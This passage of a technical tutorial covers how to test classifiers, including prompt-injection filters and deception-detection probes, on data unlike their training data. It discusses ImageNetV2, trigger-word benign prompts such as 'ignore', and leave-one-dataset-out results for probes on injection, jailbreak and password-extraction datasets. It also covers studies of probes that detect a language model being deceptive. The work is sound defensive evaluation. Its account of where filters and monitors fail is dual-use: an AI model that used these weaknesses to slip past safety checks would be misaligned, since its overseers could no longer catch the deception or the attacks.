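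The same method works for a small filter, which takes minutes to retrain. Suppose a filter trained on chats is 80% accurate on emails. The developer moves half of the labelled emails into the training data, retrains the filter and tests it on the other half. If accuracy rises to 95%, the original score was low because the training data lacked emails. If accuracy stays at 80%, the emails are hard or their labels are unreliable, and training on more emails like them probably won't help.

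Class shares are easier to control than labelling rules. Animals appear in different proportions at different cameras, so the wildlife test mixes new backgrounds with new class shares. For the tumour images, Koh and colleagues removed that difference by taking equal numbers of each class. Controlling for labelling rules requires one group of annotators to relabel a sample from every domain under a single written policy. If they reject 8% of the original labels in one domain, a gap of several points there may come entirely from the labels.

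We can't use WILDS to estimate the size of a typical drop, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large ones. They left out others, including restaurant reviews split by user and product reviews split by category, because the shift barely reduced performance. Prompt filters also vary in how well they handle new data. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation (2025)*, small classifiers based on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2 did well on new datasets and beat more resource-intensive defences. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, did poorly on benign datasets in the same comparison, a weakness its original evaluation had not revealed. A domain test should therefore include new sources of harmless prompts as well as new attacks.

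### Difficulty

A test of difficulty keeps the source and changes only how hard the cases are. The best-studied example, ImageNetV2, began as an attempt to reproduce an existing test set. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and for years researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new one by repeating the original procedure. They collected candidate images from the photo site Flickr, from about the same years. At least ten paid annotators saw each image and picked out those that fitted a class. The share of annotators who pick an image is its selection frequency. For each class, the researchers drew ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

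Every classifier did worse on the new set, most by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, sampling error accounts for only about one point. Tuning to the old test set is an unlikely explanation, because the newest classifiers had the most chance to benefit from it and so should have lost the most, but they tended to lose slightly less.

The researchers then drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from all three by hand.

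| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differed by 14 points even though the source, classes and annotators were the same. Selection frequency is therefore a useful measure of difficulty, and because it comes from people, it does not depend on any classifier's mistakes.

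Matching test sets on difficulty depends on how many people grade each image. The new set was matched to ImageNet on selection frequency and should have been as easy, but it was harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains why. If 1,000 fair coins are each flipped ten times, about one will land heads every time and look two-headed. In the same way, some confusing images get a high selection frequency from ten annotators by chance. The Flickr pool held many confusing images, while ImageNet's creators had already filtered theirs, so the images that scored high by chance ended up mostly in the new set.

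In a simple model of this process with $n$ annotators per image, the matched set is a mixture of the distribution it aims for and the unfiltered pool:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{target}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. If both are 2, ten annotators give a set that is 29% unfiltered pool, and forty give one that is 9%. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new annotators, the average selection frequency was 85% for the original images and 81% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that harder images explained all but 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop. Anyone who grades test examples this way should therefore regrade the chosen ones with new annotators and report the second grade.

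Label noise is the other trap. Annotators may reject an image because it is confusing or because its label is wrong, and the selection frequency is low either way. Suppose a classifier with two classes has true accuracy $a$, and a share $\eta$ of the test labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-\eta) + (1-a)\eta$$

A classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 94% on an easy set with 1% wrong labels and 86% on a "hard" set with 10% wrong labels, even if both sets were equally hard. Experts should therefore recheck the labels in the hardest group first.

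Grading difficulty by classifiers' errors makes this worse. *ExpGuard (2026)*, a dataset for guard models in specialised fields, calls a prompt hard if at least three of four models get it wrong, which makes 327 of its 2,275 test prompts hard. But if a prompt's label is wrong, nearly all good models will be marked wrong on it. If just 2% of the labels were wrong and each model was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, about 45 of the 327 hard prompts would be mislabelled.

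A test set built from one classifier's errors is biased against that classifier. ImageNet-A, for example, contains only images that ResNet-50 got wrong. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues found that classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A. Much of ImageNet-A's apparent difficulty was specific to ResNet-50 and similar models.

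Difficulty grades assigned without using a classifier can also fail, because they may have little to do with how often classifiers make mistakes. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation (2026)*, annotators graded 406 questions on Indian financial regulation by the number of reasoning steps needed. Accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of twelve language models. Automatic grading isn't reliable either. The best encoder model in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels? (2026)* put test questions in the right one of three levels only 63% of the time. A developer should check that scores fall from each level to the next harder one on a few classifiers other than the one under test.

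Majhi and colleagues measured the difficulty of whole test sets with a deliberately simple word-count model limited to a fixed number of features. With only 100 features, it found personal information in text with an F1 of 0.988. Flagging everything would have scored 0.938, so a high score on that dataset means little. On toxic language, the model never scored above about 0.51, even with 20,000 features. Majhi and colleagues attribute this to the dataset, but another of their classifiers reached 0.674 on the same task, so the limit comes from the word-count model.

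### Synthetic and natural shifts

Creating synthetic shifts, such as by rewriting prompts or adding noise to images, is easier than finding new sources. In 2020 Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether performance under synthetic shifts predicts performance under natural ones. This was 100 times as much testing as in earlier comparisons. The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and small pixel changes designed to fool a classifier. The seven natural shifts used unaltered images, such as those in ImageNetV2 and frames from videos.

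Classifiers that do better on ImageNet tend to do better on other test sets too. Taori and colleagues therefore measured robustness as accuracy on the shifted set beyond what a classifier's ImageNet accuracy predicts (a later section covers such predictions). Robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated only weakly with robustness to noise, blur and similar damage (0.24), and hardly at all with robustness to pixel changes designed to cause errors (−0.05). Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and at best it narrowed the gap on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

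In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021), Wiles, Gowal and colleagues trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on synthetic and real images. Pretraining on other data and training on altered copies of the images often brought large gains, but no method was best across all datasets and shifts.

Guard models show similarly mixed results. Pinneri and Louizos trained their six guards to give every paraphrase of a response the same score, and the average flip rate on ordinary paraphrases fell for all six. On unusual styles, flips of confidently safe responses fell for three guards and rose for the other three, including LLaMA Guard 8B, where they rose from 6% to 10%. The gains therefore carried over to these styles only in part, although Pinneri and Louizos report that they carried over.

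Rewrites are therefore good for finding which changes a classifier is sensitive to, but estimating its score at a new site still requires real examples from other sites.

### Trigger words in harmless prompts

Prompt filters have a convenient measure of difficulty, the number of words typical of attacks in a harmless prompt. To build the NotInject test set, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore". A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 words. Li and Liu then had a language model write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words, and checked them by hand.

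ProtectAIv2, a prompt injection detector built on DeBERTa, correctly passed 76% of the prompts with one trigger word, 48% with two and 46% with three. Li and Liu's classifier passed 91%, 89% and 81%. Meta's PromptGuard passed 3%, 0% and 0%, so even the easiest level was too hard to show how difficulty affects that filter. Every test of this kind also needs attacks, because a filter that never flags anything would pass every prompt. LlamaGuard3 passed over 99% at every level but caught only 28% of attacks in other datasets.

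Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested newer guard models on the same three levels. Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Each level had 113 prompts, so these rates represent 2 and 12 false alarms. The Wilson intervals (0.5% to 6.2% and 6.2% to 17.6%) just touch. The trend is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

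Topic is also a confound, because it varies with the number of trigger words. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 prompts with one trigger word but only 19 of those with three, while technical questions rise from 16 to 41. A filter that passed 95% of everyday questions and 75% of all others, regardless of trigger words, would score 85% on prompts with one trigger word and 78% on those with three. That is a drop of seven points from topic alone, compared with ten for Li and Liu's classifier.

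The remedy is to cross the axes, so that every topic appears at every level. *CAPTURE (2025)* partly does this with harmless trigger-word prompts in six domains, but it has only 171 of them for validation and testing, or about 28 per domain. A filter that passed 25 of 28 could have a true pass rate from 73% to 96%.

### A worked grid

Suppose a developer has trained a filter for malicious prompts on chats in plain English. The grid crosses two styles (plain English and legal jargon), two domains (help-desk chats and emails) and two levels of difficulty. An attack is easy if at least 90% of 40 readers recognise it and hard if 50% to 70% do. The developer planted a harmful instruction in every attack, so the label doesn't depend on the readers. Each of the eight cells holds 400 attacks, and the invented results are the filter's recall at one fixed threshold:

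| Domain | Difficulty | Plain English | Legal jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Easy | 97% | 94% |
| Chats | Hard | 90% | 85% |
| Emails | Easy | 88% | 83% |
| Emails | Hard | 71% | 68% |

If the developer tested only the first and last cells, they would see a drop of 29 points and could not tell what caused it. For each axis, the full grid has four comparisons in which only that axis changes. Legal jargon lowers the score by 3, 5, 5 and 3 points, an average of 4. Moving from chats to emails lowers it by 9, 19, 11 and 17, an average of 14. Moving from easy to hard lowers it by 7, 9, 17 and 15, an average of 12.

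All 3,200 attacks contribute to each average, so each average has a margin of error of about 2.4 points if the cells are independent samples. If the attacks in legal jargon are rewrites of the plain ones, pairing each rewrite with its original will usually narrow the margin for style. The margins for domain and difficulty will then be wider, because each attack and its rewrite form a cluster.

The averages don't show an interaction, where the effect of one axis depends on another. Hard attacks lower the score by 8 points in chats and 16 in emails. The 8-point gap between those two drops has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so it is probably real. The filter does worst on hard attacks in emails, so adding training examples of those would be a sensible first step.

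The interaction also limits which cells the developer can leave out. Developers often save work by testing half of the grid, chosen so that each pair of levels from different axes appears once. One such half has plain easy chats (97%), jargon hard chats (85%), plain hard emails (71%) and jargon easy emails (83%). It gives the right averages for domain and difficulty, but both styles average 84%, so jargon seems to have no effect. In the other half, jargon averages 8 points lower than plain style. With only four cells, the developer can't separate the effect of style from the interaction between domain and difficulty.

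A better plan keeps all four plain cells, where the interaction is, and tests jargon only on easy chats and hard emails. Jargon lowers the score by 3 points in both, which suggests that its effect is roughly constant. Subtracting 3 from the plain scores gives predictions of 87% for jargon in hard chats and 85% in easy emails, both within two points of the full grid. The developer can leave out those two cells and use 800 fewer attacks. The predictions would be wrong if jargon interacted with both domain and difficulty and the two effects happened to cancel. The developer can also leave out cells that will never occur in use and those in which people no longer agree on the label after the rewrite.

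Measuring false positives requires a second grid, made up of harmless prompts, with difficulty set by the number of trigger words. The weak cells may differ between the two grids, since a filter can miss attacks in emails and also flag harmless chats about "ignoring" a warning.

Cells of equal size work well for comparing axes, and Wiles and colleagues likewise test on equal shares of every combination. But the plain average recall across the eight cells, 84.5%, doesn't predict recall at a site with a different mix of attacks. If 80% of a site's attacks were plain, easy chats and the rest were spread evenly over the other seven cells, recall there would be about 94%.

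The grid's eight cells cover only two settings, because all the prompts come from one help desk and one collection of emails. Adding a third style would not add a setting.

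## Testing on whole datasets held out of training

The grid in the last section needs test data written for the purpose, but many developers have only public datasets, which they must use for both training and testing. The usual procedure is to pool the datasets, shuffle the examples and keep a random fifth for testing. Five-fold cross-validation repeats this with each fifth in turn, so that every example is used for testing once.

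A random split of the pooled data puts examples from every dataset on both sides, so the score measures how the classifier does on more data from sources it has already seen. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, say that "independent", a common description of the two parts, is a misnomer because both come from the same source.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

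If a pool held only harmless company emails and attempts to extract a password, a classifier could get every label right under a random split just by recognising emails. A similar shortcut would work well on the 17 datasets behind Fomin's held-out scores, 11 of which contain only one class. Going by the class shares that Fomin reports, a rule using only the prompt's source dataset, and always predicting that dataset's more common label, would be right on 90% of the pooled prompts. If the rule instead scored each prompt by the share of its dataset that is malicious, its AUC would be about 0.97.

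In a popular collection of fake and real news, the real articles all come from one news agency, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, trained a classifier on the collection's topic field alone. It got an F1 of 1.000 because the two classes share no topic labels. The agency's name also appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.

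When Verma cleaned the data by removing the topic field, the agency's name and 6,251 duplicate articles, the classifier's F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. Deleting the 1,000 most heavily weighted words as well lowered it only to 0.926, so the classifier was relying on house style spread over thousands of words. On LIAR, an independent collection of fact-checked claims, its AUC was close to chance, as were those of two other models trained on the news articles (0.54 to 0.57). LIAR's claims are much shorter than news articles, which probably explains some of the drop.

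### The procedure, its origin and its cost

Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents a classifier from using what it has learned about a test dataset's source. With $K$ datasets $D_1, \dots, D_K$, the steps are:

1. Remove all of dataset $D_i$ from the training data.
2. Repeat the whole training procedure on the other $K-1$ datasets, including any choice of features or settings.
3. Test the resulting classifier on $D_i$.
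4. Put $D_i$ back, and do the same for every other dataset.
5. Train the final classifier on all $K$ datasets.

The result is a list of $K$ scores, one for each dataset:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{Metric}\left(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_i}$ is the classifier trained without $D_i$.

The method comes from domain generalization, a field that tries to train classifiers to work on kinds of data absent from training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces the field to work from 2011 and 2013. Medical statisticians use the same procedure, with hospitals or regions in place of datasets, and call it internal-external cross-validation. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate. Its developers had data on 74,944 people in nine regions of the UK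 and held out each region in turn. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.77 every time.

Testing this way requires $K$ rounds of training, which is trivial for a linear probe but can be prohibitive for a large network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine training methods on seven image collections.

The second step is easy to get wrong. A developer who tries several settings and keeps the one with the best held-out scores has used the test data to choose the settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest choosing them by holding out each training dataset in turn. With 17 datasets, this means training 17 × 16 = 272 more classifiers for every combination of settings, which is still feasible for a probe.

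### Results on 18 datasets of prompts

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, used the method to test filters for malicious prompts. The data were 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, most of them capped at 10,000 prompts, and 47% of the prompts were malicious. The main classifier was the linear probe described in the first section, trained separately on the activations of four language models.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, held-out datasets |
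|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The four probes score about equally well in cross-validation, but on held-out datasets their scores are all at least eight points lower and differ by up to nine points. Using a larger model doesn't seem to fix this by itself, since a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had a held-out AUC of 0.910. Fomin reports each model at the layer with the best or nearly the best held-out accuracy, so even the held-out scores may be slightly too high.

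For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the individual datasets ran from 42.8% to 99.6%:

| Held-out dataset | Contents | Prompts | Malicious | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| BIPIA | instructions planted in emails, code and tables | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks and injections | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
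| LLMail | injections in emails | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Deepset | prompt injections | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks and role-play | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
| WildJailbreak | role-play jailbreaks | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| Enron | company emails | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
| AdvBench | harmful requests | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
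| 10k Prompts | varied requests | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | prompts for everyday tasks | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| SafeGuard | attacks that manipulate context | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| OpenOrca | instructions | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| InjecAgent | instructions planted in tool results | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| Dolly | instructions | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |

Sampling error is small compared with these differences. Even for HarmBench, the smallest dataset, the margin of error is about five points. The scores on the benign datasets may be a little high, because about a tenth of the prompts, all of them benign, have exact copies in another dataset. When a dataset containing one of these prompts is held out, the copy stays in the training data.

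A low score on a held-out dataset can come from its absence in training or from the difficulty of its examples. For the six datasets with official test sets, Fomin compared accuracy on the test set, with the rest of the dataset in training, to accuracy with the whole dataset held out. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on Jayavibhav, from 99.5% to 79.4% on Mosscap, from 95.8% to 77.8% on Qualifire and from 99.2% to 82.6% on Enron. These four datasets are easy for a probe that has trained on them, so most of the loss comes from their absence. On Deepset, the probe scored only 80.2% even with Deepset in training, so its held-out score of 77.7% mostly reflects hard or doubtful examples. Accuracy on SafeGuard fell by about one point.

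A good score on one dataset with one language model is also weak evidence about how well a probe will work on other models. The Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, but the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none. The probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught 29% with activations from one layer and 65% with those from another. On BIPIA, moving the Llama-3.1-8B probe from the final layer to layer 19 cut accuracy from 63% to 7%. Cross-validation did not reveal such differences between models.

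The poor results are partly due to the threshold. These accuracies all use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Across all held-out predictions, lowering the threshold to 0.01 raised F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. As with the MTK detector, a very low recall may therefore reflect the threshold more than the ranking. No threshold would give good results on BIPIA, where the AUC was only 0.655.

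### Do shortcuts explain the gap?

Fomin first tested whether a logistic regression could identify a prompt's source dataset from its activations. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% using the raw activations, while guessing among the 18 datasets would give 5.6%. A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt, that are meant to be easier to interpret.

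This kind of dataset-identity classifier dates from 2011, when Torralba and Efros trained one to tell 12 image collections apart. A modern version in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) identifies which of three large collections an image came from with 84.7% accuracy. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that such results exaggerate how different the collections are, because typical image sizes vary between collections and resizing leaves traces that a network can detect. When they grouped images by content instead, the groups matched the collections hardly better than chance. Their objection is sound if the question is whether datasets differ in meaning, but a filter can use a trace of formatting as a shortcut just as easily as a difference in meaning. The more serious limitation is that a dataset-identity classifier shows only that shortcuts are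 available, not whether a filter uses them.

To look for shortcuts in use, Fomin measured how much the weight of each feature depends on a single dataset. Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ when all datasets are in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight with dataset $i$ held out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A retention near 1 means that the weight hardly changes whichever dataset is missing. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was held out. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5, which covers 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it rises from 14% of the features at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

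Calling a feature a "shortcut" because it has low retention overstates the evidence. Mosscap is almost the only source of password attacks in the collection, so a feature that genuinely detects them would lose much of its weight when Mosscap is held out. Mosscap accounts for more of the 14 features than any other dataset. Deleting all 14 lowered the average AUC on mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features took over, much as other words did in the fake news data. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

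Seven attempts to repair the probe had little effect:

| Repair | Change in overall held-out score |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Weight examples by the inverse of their dataset's size | −1.0 point |
| Weight them by the inverse square root of its size | −0.5 points |
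| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 points |
| Balance malicious and benign examples | −0.1 to 0.0 points |
| Delete the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 points |

The second repair, which removed the directions that identify a dataset, was the most informative. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall score by only 0.02 points. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to carry some information about attacks too, since removing them would otherwise have helped or done nothing. The other failures fit Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's finding that, on images, careful ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for new domains.

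### Other probes on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on one malicious and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-back examples from the same two datasets. But on HarmBench, a probe on Gemma-3-27B detected none of the harmful requests.

They then had GPT-4o make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes evidently relied more on a request's phrasing than on its subject.

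More training datasets seem to help, at least when one of them resembles the test set. Wang and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.1-8B caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on which malicious dataset they were trained on. Fomin's probes on the same model caught 91%, but their training data included HarmBench, another list of harmful requests. When Fomin held out both lists at once, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

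Probes for deception show the same gap. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes to detect deception by a language model. Each training example is a factual statement that follows an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. With the standard pair of instructions, the AUC on ten other datasets ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

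The researchers trained 2,000 probes to find out which training choices matter. The wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the choice of factual statements 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. On a second language model, the wording explained 71.0%. These shares depend on the options tried, and testing a wider range of layers might have increased the layer's share. Still, adding more facts to such a training set would probably help little, because the instructions define what the probe learns to detect. The best single wording raised the average AUC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Picking the best wording for each dataset gave 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the wordings were picked using the test results.

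The activations may contain the signal needed for a new dataset even when the probe misses it. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a deception probe on role-play and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. They then restricted the probe to between 8 and 15 directions in the activations, chosen using labels from the test dataset. The probe, still trained only on role-play, reached AUCs of 0.929 and 0.832 on the two harder datasets. When a language model chose the directions from descriptions, without test labels, the AUCs were 0.881 and 0.662. This result is more hopeful than the seven failed repairs, but it covers only one language model and one training set.

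### Objections to the method

Averaging the held-out scores assumes that the datasets are a fair sample of the settings where the classifier will be used. Public datasets are not a fair sample, because researchers publish whatever they could collect or generate. Fomin concedes that the scores could be too high or too low for real traffic. In medicine, *Untapped potential of multicenter studies* similarly notes that holding out hospitals does not guarantee that a model will work in care settings missing from the data. The nine UK regions gave very similar scores, but those scores would be weak evidence of how well the model works in another country's hospitals.

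It is best to hold out whatever will be new in use. If a filter will receive familiar attacks from new sources, holding out one dataset at a time is about right. If it will receive new kinds of attack, the developer should hold out whole categories, as in the test that removed HarmBench and AdvBench together. Datasets built from shared templates should also go in the same fold.

When a dataset contains only one class, accuracy on it is either recall or the share of benign prompts passed. The plain average of Fomin's 17 accuracies mixes these two measures, which move in opposite directions when the threshold changes. A filter that flagged nothing would average about 45%. Class shares also differ between datasets in other fields. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) argues for this method in recognising facial movements, where one movement occurs in 65% of the examples in one dataset and 1% in another.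 Reports should therefore give recall and the false-positive rate separately.

AUC can't be computed on a dataset with only one class, so Fomin pooled the held-out predictions from all the folds. Pooling can bias the result downwards, as Austin, Pe'er and Korem showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024). Holding out Mosscap cuts the malicious share of the training data from 47% to 41%, while holding out Dolly raises it to 52%. A classifier whose scores lean towards the average of its training labels will then score Mosscap's prompts lower than Dolly's, when they should score higher. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, Austin and colleagues got an average of 0.23 from logistic regression when they held out single examples. The effect shrinks with larger folds, and Fomin's classifier gives the two classes equal total weight in every fold, which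 should remove most of it.

Even with equal weights, the probe may associate a format with a label. When LLMail is held out, the 10,000 benign Enron emails stay in training, and the probe may learn from them that emails are safe. When Enron is held out, the probe may learn from LLMail that emails are dangerous. Enron had the lowest accuracy of the five benign datasets, which is consistent with this explanation. A developer could test it by holding out both datasets together. But the gap also appears on datasets that contain both classes, with losses of 25 points on Jayavibhav and 18 on Qualifire.

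The 17 scores belong to 17 different classifiers, none of which is the one the developer will install. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets, not the error of the model at hand. Leave-one-dataset-out likewise tests a training procedure. The final classifier has one more dataset to learn from, so it will probably do slightly better on a new one. But more training data doesn't always help, since accuracy on LLMail rose by ten points when the other two datasets of planted instructions were also left out of training. The folds can also differ considerably, since holding out BIPIA removes 29% of the malicious prompts. A developer who needs a score for the final classifier itself has to keep a few datasets out of training altogether.

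Finally, all these datasets were fixed before anyone trained the probe, so the method measures static shift and doesn't test the probe against attackers who adapt to their target. Fomin cites work in which such attackers got past twelve recent defences. Comparisons with rival filters also need care, particularly when the author works in the security business. In the paper's results, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3% of injections hidden in outside data and the probe caught 20.5%, although Fomin writes that the probe does better when both have the same rate. At a rate of 3%, the probe caught 60.4% and LlamaGuard 27.4%.

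## How far scores vary from one test set to the next

Fomin's probe scored between 42.8% and 99.6% on the 17 datasets held out of its training. An operator can use these scores to estimate the probe's average score over similar datasets or its score on the next one. The estimate for the next dataset is far less precise, and collecting more datasets improves it only a little.

### The two-level model

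The first section wrote a score as the sum of an average, a deviation for the setting and sampling noise. Medical statisticians call this a random-effects model and use it to combine results from separate studies, a practice known as meta-analysis. Its standard form adds a normal distribution at each level:

$$\text{score}_j = \mu + u_j + e_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad e_j \sim N(0, s_j^2)$$

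Here $s_j$ is the standard error of the score in setting $j$, calculated with the formulas for a single test set, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation between sets. The sampling error within a set is independent of the variation between sets, so an observed score has variance $\tau^2 + s_j^2$.

The central limit theorem justifies the normal distribution for $e_j$ when test sets are large. Nothing similar justifies it for $u_j$. Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, say that researchers usually assume it for convenience. (The next section gives bounds that do without it.)

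Nobody can observe $\tau$ directly, because the scores also contain noise. With $k$ test sets, the variance $S^2$ of the observed scores estimates $\tau^2$ plus the average noise variance, so a simple estimate is

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\left(0,\; S^2 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_j s_j^2\right)$$

In the invented example of ten websites with 1,000 prompts each, the scores have a variance of 107.6 squared points. Noise accounts for only about 1.0 of this, so $\hat\tau$ is about 10.3 points.

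Most software uses more elaborate estimates. The DerSimonian-Laird method compares a weighted version of the observed variance with what noise alone would produce. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) finds the $\tau$ that best explains the scores, after accounting for the average also being an estimate. Either way, the software gives each score a weight of $1/(s_j^2 + \hat\tau^2)$. If $\hat\tau$ is much larger than the noise, the weights are almost equal and a plain average is good enough.

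### Two intervals from the same scores

Suppose that the noise variance is $s^2$ in every setting. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is then the plain average of the $k$ scores, and its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{s^2}{k}$$

Labelling more examples in each setting reduces $s^2$, but only testing in more settings reduces $\tau^2/k$.

The true score in a new setting is $\mu + u_{\text{new}}$, so it differs from the estimate by $u_{\text{new}} - (\hat\mu - \mu)$. These two terms are independent because the new setting played no part in the estimate. Their variances therefore add up to $\tau^2 + \text{Var}(\hat\mu)$. Snell and colleagues give the resulting intervals with multipliers from Student's t-distribution, to allow for the uncertainty in $\hat\tau$:

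$$\text{confidence interval for the average:} \quad \hat\mu \pm t_{k-1}\sqrt{\text{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

$$\text{prediction interval for a new setting:} \quad \hat\mu \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \text{Var}(\hat\mu)}$$

As $k$ grows, $\text{Var}(\hat\mu)$ goes to zero and both multipliers approach 1.96. The confidence interval therefore shrinks to a point, while the prediction interval approaches $\pm 1.96\,\tau$. The table gives the margins for an average accuracy of 87%, 1,000 examples per set and a $\tau$ of 10 points.

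| Test sets | Average, τ known | New setting, τ known | Average, τ estimated | New setting, τ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±8.8 | ±21.5 | ±12.5 | ±34.9 |
| 10 | ±6.2 | ±20.6 | ±7.2 | ±24.2 |
| 20 | ±4.4 | ±20.1 | ±4.7 | ±21.5 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±19.7 | ±2.0 | ±19.9 |

Going from 5 test sets to 20 narrows the estimated margin for a new setting from 35 points to 22, almost entirely because the developer can estimate $\tau$ more precisely. Going from 20 to 100 narrows it by less than two more points. The formula gives a range for the true score in the new setting. To get a range for the measured score, the developer also needs to add the noise variance of the new test set under the square root.

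The two intervals often give opposite impressions of the same data. *Risk prediction models for prolonged postoperative opioid use* pooled 35 AUCs and found an average of 0.794, with a confidence interval of 0.751 to 0.832. The prediction interval ran from 0.512, barely better than guessing, to 0.934. The AUCs came from different models, so the spread reflects differences between models as well as between hospitals. Three of the AUCs were 0.95 or higher, all from models tested only on their training data or on data from the same source. Excluding those three narrowed the prediction interval to 0.585 to 0.889.

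### The 17 held-out scores

Fomin's 17 accuracies have a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. Sampling noise accounts for an average of only about 0.9 squared points of the total variance of 269, so $\hat\tau$ is also 16.4 points. Even HarmBench, with only 400 prompts, gets 2% less weight than the largest datasets.

| What the calculation treats as the sample | Standard error | 95% interval |
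|---|---|---|
| 105,034 prompts | 0.12 points | 81.6% to 82.0% |
| 17 datasets, for the average | 4.0 points | 72% to 89% |
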